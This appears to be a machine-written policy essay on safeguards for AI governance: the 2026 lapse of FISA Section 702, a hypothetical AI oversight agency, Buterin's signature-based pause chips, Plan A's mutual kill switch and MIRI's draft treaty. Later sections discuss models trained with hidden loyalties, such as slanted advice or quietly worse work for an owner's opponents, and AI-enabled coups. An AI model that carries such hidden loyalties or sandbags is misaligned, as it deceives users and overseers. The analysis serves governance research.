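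In the final dispute, talks between the parties collapsed over Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting Director of National Intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026). Trump then refused to support a renewal unless Congress also passed a voting bill, according to Viviani's *Trump won't back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too* (2026). Neither issue had much to do with how the programme worked. An expiry date gives leverage to anyone who can block the renewal, including people who want something unrelated.

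The lapse did not stop the collection either, because the court had approved another year of surveillance on 17 March 2026 and the law lets existing approvals run their full term. The Brennan Center notes that Yahoo challenged a similar rule in 2008 by refusing to comply after an earlier law had lapsed, and the court ordered it to obey. Without a new law, the government will generally need a court order for each target after March 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), two senior Republican senators have urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order could leave the surveillance with fewer safeguards than the expired law provided.

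Supporters have a serious case for renewing Section 702. By the government's estimate, over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). In November the attorney general and the heads of intelligence asked Congress to restore it. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that some members want to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before January, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, also want to renew it before the new Congress meets (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

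More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill and want officials to get a warrant before they search for Americans. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A warrant rule would protect only Americans, and most of ChatGPT's billion users must live elsewhere, since the United States has far fewer than 500 million inhabitants.

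Section 702 might matter directly for AI. In 2024 Congress expanded the companies that must help with the collection to include most businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. CyberScoop reports that the undisclosed target of the change was data centres. The wording seems broad enough to cover those that run chatbots.

### A founding law for an invented agency

Suppose a country sets up an agency to keep a register of AI chips, inspect large training runs and check companies' safety tests. Its founding law allows it to use data only to find undeclared chips, check training runs and tests, and investigate breaches of the AI safety rules, and adding another purpose requires a new statute.

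The agency may never collect users' conversations, lists of who uses a model, researchers' travel records or private messages, or information about anyone's political views. It also may not buy this data or ask another agency for it. The Global Network Initiative recommends the same safeguards for data that governments buy as for data they demand. A separate law deals with credible threats to life in chats, so this agency doesn't need access to the chats.

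Training logs stay with the companies, much as bank records stay with the bank under the law that de Mello Barreto uses as a model. A log shows a training run's dates, chips, software and amount of computing, and which employees started it. The agency holds only a summary and a hash of the log, so it can later check whether a company has altered it. Companies delete the logs after five years, and a court may extend that period only for a particular run under investigation.

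| Who | What they may see |
|---|---|
| The agency's analysts | The size, date and place of each declared run |
| Inspectors assigned to a company | Full logs of the runs they are inspecting, with employees' names hidden |
| Inspectors with a judge's order | The names in a particular log |
| Police and intelligence agencies | Nothing, unless a judge finds evidence of a serious crime under the AI safety law |
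| Ministers | Published totals |
| The company | Its own logs, and a list of everyone who opened them |
| The oversight board | Everything, including the access log |

In an emergency, the agency's director may reveal the names without an order, but must ask a judge for approval within 72 hours.

These rules govern access to data, so the law also needs rules against misuse that requires no private information. The agency chooses whom to inspect by a published formula and a random draw. It must give written reasons if it refuses a licence or stops a training run, and the company can appeal to a court that must decide within three weeks. The agency may not consider the political slant of a model's answers. Its power to see names in logs expires every three years, along with any orders issued under it. The chip register does not expire, because an owner could hide chips during even a short lapse.

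### A minister asks for a critic's records

A university researcher publicly accuses a minister of exaggerating the safety of a model the government uses. The minister asks the agency for everything it has on her.

Under a cooperative government, an official refuses the minister's request because ministers may see only published totals, and records it in the access log. The minister then says that the researcher may be training a forbidden model. The agency's purposes include investigating such training, so its lawyers could take the allegation to a judge. They would have to disclose that it came from the minister, who is in a public dispute with the researcher. A lawyer appointed to argue the researcher's side points out that no chips are missing and that the university's power consumption looks normal, and the judge turns the agency down.

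If a supplier's records showed that a researcher's laboratory had bought forty undeclared chips, the judge would probably let inspectors see the logs of what ran on them, but not her emails. Either way, the agency must tell her within a year, and she can complain to a tribunal. The board publishes how many requests ministers have made. These safeguards might give a guilty researcher a few extra days, which is a real drawback, though the director's emergency power reduces it.

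Suppose a new government dismisses the oversight board and appoints a loyal director, and the minister asks again. The director wants to help, but the agency has only a few lines about the university's training runs and no record of what the researcher has asked a chatbot or where she has travelled. To see her name in the full logs, the director has to persuade a judge, mislead one or claim an emergency. Misleading a judge may well work, as it did in the Page case. But the university will see that someone opened the logs, and the court holds hashes that would reveal any change to the agency's own records. An employee who objects can no longer go to the board but can still go to a judge or a legislative committee.

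The director might do better with selective enforcement. Inspectors could visit the researcher's laboratory every month, and the agency could stop the laboratory's next training run on a pretext. The university could show a court that the formula and the draw had not selected the laboratory that often. The university would probably win, but the researcher might lose months of work by then. The government would have harassed her without learning much about her private life.

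Two changes would make this harder. The first is to suspend the power to see names whenever the board lacks a quorum, so that a government that fires the board loses the power it wanted to abuse. The chip register and ordinary inspections should continue during the suspension, or a president who disliked AI regulation could stop it all by dismissing a few board members.

The second option is to put the watchdog where the executive can't dismiss its members. In the United States, Congress could give the job to a body like its own audit office, whose head only Congress can remove. Under earlier Supreme Court rulings, such a body could inspect the access log and publish its findings, but not give the agency orders.

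### Do safeguards fail when they are most needed?

A government determined to persecute its critics can fire the watchdog, mislead the judges and, if it controls the legislature, repeal the founding law. The safeguards might then restrain only the governments that need them least. Events since 2025 give this objection some force, because the president quickly disabled a board that Congress had designed to be independent.

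One reply is that much misuse doesn't come from determined governments. The FBI analyst who searched for 19,000 political donors was probably not carrying out a president's plan, and requiring a reason or a lawyer's approval might well have prevented the search. Safeguards also make deliberate abuse harder to carry out and easier to discover. The FBI ran COINTELPRO, its secret campaign against domestic political groups, for fifteen years before burglars exposed it. The improper searches about the 2020 protests became public within three years, because government lawyers reviewed the bureau's searches and a court published an opinion. Two cases prove little, but they fit the expectation that safeguards bring abuse to light sooner. Earlier discovery gives courts, journalists and voters a chance to act while they can still make a difference.

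The reply is weaker for some kinds of data than for others. A government that breaks the rules on a register of chips gains some leverage over companies, which can fight back in court. Breaking the rules on an archive of conversations gives it the secrets of millions of people at once, and no later ruling can undo that. Safeguards can even increase that danger. A legislature may agree to create the archive only because a board will oversee it, and a later government can remove the board and keep the archive. Legislators should therefore decide what an agency may collect on the assumption that its watchdog will eventually be removed.

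## Shared control, public records and whether the safeguards would last

A president can dismiss a domestic watchdog, but has much less power over a foreign government, or over documents that thousands of people have already downloaded. Some proposals therefore give foreign or international bodies a say in whether AI chips may run, or make enough information about AI research public for outsiders to spot abuse themselves.

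### A signature every week

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes in *d/acc* a way to pause AI everywhere without letting anyone pause a particular company. He would rather rely on liability, which makes people pay for the harm their AI causes. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare for a dangerous advance.

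For this soft pause, manufacturers would put a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware. Once a week, the chip would check for digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The hardware would keep running for another week only if all three had signed. The same signatures would work on every machine in the world, so the bodies could not keep one company's chips running while they stopped another's. The chip could also require proof that the signatures are on a blockchain, a public ledger, which would prevent anyone from secretly giving them to a favoured army.

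Buterin cares about this because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster, and safety laws usually exempt them. The design also protects against selective enforcement. An official who disliked Anthropic could not use the signatures to target it, whereas the export order of June 2026 applied only to Anthropic's models. The system collects no conversations, names or training logs, so no one could search it for critics.

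Consumer devices would be exempt, and Buterin expects people to resist any extension to them because going online every week would be a nuisance. He calls the idea a stopgap, because a task that takes a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin replied that an emergency pause button would be better than slowing AI down now, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*.

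### How easy should it be to stop AI?

Under Buterin's rule, any one of the three bodies can stop AI by refusing to sign. A body might refuse because it sees a real danger, or because its host government threatens its staff. Requiring only two signatures would keep one coerced body from stopping AI, but AI might then keep running in a real emergency that only one body recognized.

Suppose that each body has a 2% chance of wrongly refusing to sign at some point in a year, and a 70% chance of refusing in a real emergency. If the bodies decide independently and any wrongful refusals overlap, the results are:

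| Signatures needed to keep AI running | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance of a stop in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.9% | 97% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 78% |
| One of three | 0.0008% | 34% |

With these invented figures, Buterin's rule would almost never miss an emergency, but it would have about a 45% chance of causing at least one wrongful stop in ten years. A wrongful stop may be acceptable if the missing signature arrives a few days later. It is much worse if a government has captured one of the bodies and demands something in return for its signature. A government that depends little on AI would lose little by making that threat.

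### A rival with a kill switch

Under Plan A's joint slowdown, the United States and China could each shut down the other's chips. The United States would build nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that the chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country. If either country caught the other secretly racing towards superintelligence, it would stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

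The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine. Each country would keep a smaller protected reserve, sized to roughly match the balance between countries before the deal. The aim is to make progress reversible if the deal collapses, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Plan A needs something this drastic because the plan lets the world keep building chips while it holds back software. Forethought estimates that total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times as fast. So if the deal broke down in 2033, an acceleration that would have taken a year might take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the same acceleration might take less than a day.

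Forethought sees three ways the threat could fail. A country might not detect cheating within days, and detecting it later could be too late. The cheater might disable the kill switches and send troops to defend its data centres. Or the victim might decide not to retaliate. Forethought worries most about the last, because the victim would lose its own data centres by retaliating and would not erase the cheater's lead. Retaliation would also have to extend to chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

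A third power complicates this further. If Europe caught up and placed some data centres near the United States and others near China, neither country alone could stop Europe. The United States would then depend on China for part of its security.

Forethought suggests highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a software fault or a hacker could then destroy much of two economies. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that deliberately exposed data centres may invite seizure, sabotage or a first strike during a false alarm. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries.

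The mutual kill switch is a worse safeguard against political misuse than Buterin's signatures. Unless the "continue" messages were identical for every chip, China could stop one American company and spare its competitors. Nobody else could block this, and only the fear of retaliation would discourage it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that a country less dependent on AI chips might use the switch simply to weaken its rival.

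### Two governments with a veto

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, relies on voting rules. It would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council appoints and can recall the Director-General, who runs the treaty's technical body. It also sets the budget and approves challenge inspections of suspicious sites. It can take new decisions only by consensus, and either country can veto what the technical body does.

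The vetoes make it hard for one superpower to use the treaty against the other. If American officials tried to ban harmless research because a Chinese company was good at it, China could veto the ban. In an emergency, the Director-General may change the compute thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

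A veto can also protect a country that cheats. If challenge inspections require consensus, as the draft's wording suggests, China could block the inspection of a secret Chinese data centre. The United States would then have to rely on its intelligence services, whose work the draft explicitly supports.

Vetoes also do not prevent abuse that both governments want. The council may invite other countries to its discussions, but they have no vote unless it admits them as members. Scher and colleagues defend this by saying that it reflects who has power over AI and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Other countries would have little more influence under Plan A. Astral Codex Ten describes them under that plan as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

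### Who decides what is too dangerous?

In Plan A, countries settle disagreements over safety rules by bargaining, with no equivalent of the council's voting rules. In its scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method because a model could gain abilities after release that its safety tests did not cover. Chinese regulators think it is fine. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they "bargain and threaten", and Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries. In general, a practice becomes illegal everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

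The critic calls this half a deal because it explains how each country could cripple the other's economy, but not how they would settle a smaller disagreement. An agreement is supposed to narrow what countries fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure does. Without such a procedure, a government might reasonably refuse to put its data centres within a rival's reach. The critic also sees no reason to expect wise decisions from a contest of bargaining power. A procedure acceptable to both countries would be hard to find, since neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

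Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks transparency and mutual shutdown would be a significant improvement even if governments otherwise had to manage without a clear plan.

The critic's argument is stronger, though a default rule would help. Plan A already has a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. If the ceiling could rise only when both governments agreed in writing, a failed phone call would leave it unchanged, and nobody would need to make threats. Under MIRI's draft, too, a proposal fails without consensus. But either country could withhold consent to win unrelated concessions, as American politicians did when Section 702 came up for renewal.

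### People inside an authoritarian state

Shared control protects governments from each other much better than it protects citizens from their own government. If a member state used its AI systems to find and arrest dissidents, a signing body under Buterin's scheme could protest only by stopping every AI data centre in the world. Under Plan A, the rival superpower could retaliate only by sacrificing its own data centres, which it would be very unlikely to do for foreign dissidents. Under MIRI's draft, the accused government could veto any response by the council.

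A written ban on political misuse would be worth having, but INTERPOL's experience with such a ban shows that it would not be enough. Foreign inspectors would not fully solve the problem either. A dissident has no reason to assume that they are friendly, and the Iraqi inspections showed that they may be working for someone else.

These schemes can best protect such people by not giving their government new information or powers. Buterin's signatures do well by this standard because they reveal nothing about anyone. Plan A does worse because it would require equipment that could expose what people ask AI systems.

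### Four ways to open up the research

Plan A's other main safeguard is publicity. Its writers considered four ways to handle information about frontier research:

- **Total research transparency:** Companies publish nearly all their algorithms, code and documentation. Model weights, much of the training data and a few other secrets stay inside the data centres.
- **Filtered transparency:** Researchers work inside a secure zone with American and Chinese auditors. The public sees only reports that both sides have approved, possibly with parts blacked out.
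- **Algorithmic security:** Researchers and auditors live on site and may not leave or send information out. Finished models still go to other data centres that serve customers.
- **Shutdown:** Governments ban AI research that needs a lot of computing, so there is little left to publish. This resembles MIRI's proposal.

They prefer total research transparency. This would not cover customers' conversations because, as 80,000 Hours notes, data centres that serve customers would remain private.

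Each research data centre would keep two internal databases. One would hold model weights and other sensitive material, which no human could view directly. The other would hold code, records of the AI systems' reasoning and similar material. Anyone could request items from the second database, and a copy of everything that left the building would go into a public database. Members of the public could also buy computing time at the centre and run experiments on the newest models.

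Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte per second would make the weights harder to steal, but for models of today's size the limit alone is not much protection. A thief with the whole connection could copy out one terabyte, the size of the largest open models today, in about twelve days. Astral Codex Ten expects such a theft to take decades, which at this speed would require a model of several hundred terabytes. A thief would also have to disguise the file, because all outgoing data becomes public.

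The AI Futures Project has made rough guesses about how much would leak to secret projects, and stresses that it has no security experts. One of the plan's writers has extended them into the other estimates in this table:

| Option | Algorithms that leak | All AI progress that leaks | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 38% | 90% |
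| Filtered transparency | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 7% | 0% |

The middle column assumes that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and data and the other half from the computing used to produce the weights, which rarely leak. If the guesses are about right, moving from filtered to total transparency gives secret projects another 14% of AI progress and the public more than twice as much safety information. The plan's writers accept that trade because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects.

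### What publication could expose

A company could train a model to secretly serve its owner's interests, for example by giving slanted political advice or by quietly doing worse work for the owner's opponents. Plan A calls this a hidden loyalty and argues that total transparency would nearly eliminate the danger, because a company that lied about a model's values would leave a paper trail. American and Chinese monitors would make sure that the published record matched what the company did, so the two governments would have to collude to keep a hidden loyalty secret.

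That seems too optimistic. Much of the training data would stay in the database that no human can view directly, and training data is an obvious place to hide a loyalty. Outsiders could still test the model and ask why so much data was secret. Hiding a loyalty would become harder and riskier, but still possible.

Publication would also help people judge regulators. If a company complains that officials are punishing it for its politics, the officials may be corrupt, or they may be doing their job while the company tries to discredit them. In June 2026, outsiders could not tell which explanation applied to the order against Claude Fable. With public access to every frontier model, other researchers could have checked within days whether competing models had the same weakness. Under filtered transparency, this check would depend on auditors, who might be too busy to notice regulators' bias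 or might have the same bias themselves.

The plan lists several of its own drawbacks. Secret projects would get most new algorithms. Companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests of how often their models misbehave. They would also have less reason to pay for safety research that competitors could copy, so governments would have to subsidise it. The leading companies would lose their main advantage over competitors and might demand compensation. Much of the US government would also dislike sharing discoveries with China.

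The public database could also create a privacy problem. It would log what AI researchers do in the research data centres and what outsiders ask to see. Unless the log left out names, an intelligence service could use it to choose people to recruit or pressure, and a journalist investigating a company would reveal the investigation with the first request. The plan's writers oppose surveillance of researchers as a way to stop leaks. Replacing names with numbers in the public copy and delaying the publication of outsiders' requests would be more consistent with that position.

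### If the deal collapses

Past arms control agreements give little reason to expect a deal of this kind to be permanent. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but New START broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. One of Plan A's writers estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years, or about 7% a year if the risk is constant.

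Some safeguards would outlast the deal. Published research would remain available, and a government could not recover conversations that a company had truly deleted. But shared control would end at once, because neither country would let the other keep control of a switch. The monitoring equipment would stay in the data centres under the control of whoever held the buildings.

The deal's collapse could also leave a more dangerous balance of power. Forethought notes that Plan A would let China nearly catch up with the United States in computing and algorithms. If the deal failed and neither side destroyed its data centres, China would have a much better chance of winning the race, which Forethought thinks would probably produce a single global dictator. Forethought still believes that the plan reduces the danger from AI itself by more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

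### Are the safeguards detachable?

A government might also keep the deal and drop only the parts that restrain it. A commenter in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this could happen to any plan. The reasoning has five premises:

1. Every plan for managing advanced AI depends on a group of governments or companies to carry it out.
2. Each plan that spreads power has a twin, identical except that the group keeps the power for itself.
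3. The twin controls dangerous AI just as well, because the safeguards are detachable.
4. The group would therefore prefer the twin, and its members can agree among themselves to share the power.
5. Nobody outside the group is strong enough to stop them.

If all five are true, any plan with good safeguards will turn into the same plan without them. The commenter's example is Plan A without zero data retention. China might accept Plan A because it fears losing the race, but that fear gives it no reason to want conversations kept private. Similarly, the critic calls Plan A's approach to privacy "a hope, which is not a plan", because the plan has an elaborate system of threats to stop countries from leaving the deal but nothing comparable to make them respect privacy.

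The commenter makes an exception for stopping advanced AI altogether, since nobody can seize control of a system that does not exist. But the governments enforcing a halt could secretly continue their own research, and Buterin's worry that militaries will exempt themselves applies directly here. The commenter's argument, if it works, therefore also counts against a halt.

The third and fourth premises are weaker than they look. The powerful need some of the safeguards themselves. Each superpower wants the other's research published because that makes cheating easier to notice, so neither would willingly let the other drop transparency. Buterin's signatures can't exempt one army without a change to the hardware. Zero data retention is much easier to drop, because neither superpower needs it to check on the other.

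The group may also disagree about what to drop. Another participant in the discussion suggested that European governments would build strong checks because they would want to process state secrets with AI that they could not use to spy on each other. Companies with equally good models might also compete on privacy. But the critic doubts that a service built for European ministries would be open to foreign citizens, and an authoritarian government could block its people from using it anyway.

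On the fifth premise, the commenter accepts that a well-informed public could in theory insist on the safeguards, but strongly doubts that voters would. The record is mixed, since Congress tightened the rules on searches of Section 702 data but a president disabled the board that was supposed to oversee them.

### Would leaving AI unmonitored be worse?

Kokotajlo replies, as he does about the privacy rules, that any plan could lose its safeguards. The announcement of *AI 2040: Plan A* calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". That is a fair defence against critics who offer no alternative, but it does not show that all plans would be equally bad without their safeguards. Plan A without its safeguards would include equipment for reading most of what people do with AI, while a chip register without its safeguards would include a list of buildings.

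A stronger reply is that power may become even more concentrated without any monitoring. Scher and colleagues make this argument for their treaty. In a 2025 study of AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought explain how it could happen. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help. In August 1991, for example, Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials might obey such orders.

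The study describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could commission AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader instead of to the law. A company's executives could build hidden loyalties into the AI systems the army uses. Or a small group could keep the best models for itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else. Secrecy would help with all three. Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the case rests on reasoning about what AI may be able to do.

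This is a good argument for monitoring AI companies by publishing how they train their models, auditing the models that armies and ministries use, and checking who has access to the most capable ones. It does not support keeping records of what ordinary users say, since an archive of conversations would help people plotting a coup find their opponents. A government that cites the danger of a coup should therefore have to explain how each kind of monitoring would make a coup harder.

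The last reply is that abuse is harder if more companies and countries have frontier AI. If one company's model gives slanted answers, others can expose it and customers can leave. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that spreading power this way is one of Plan A's stated aims. According to Forethought, the plan would give the United States 35% of the world's computing power by 2040, China 20% and other countries 45%. Spreading power would help most in countries where people can choose a foreign service and read what foreign researchers publish. It would help much less where the government controls the internet, and having many companies offers little protection if the same government can give orders to all of them.

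Plan A eventually relies on AI to help guard against abuse. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are trustworthy, governments would let AI control things like nuclear missiles, while elected politicians and other leaders continued to make everyday policy. A president who attempted a coup could not use the missiles. This safeguard would be hard to remove, which is an advantage only if the systems really are trustworthy. If the systems were secretly loyal to someone, that person would control the missiles, and no government could easily take them back.
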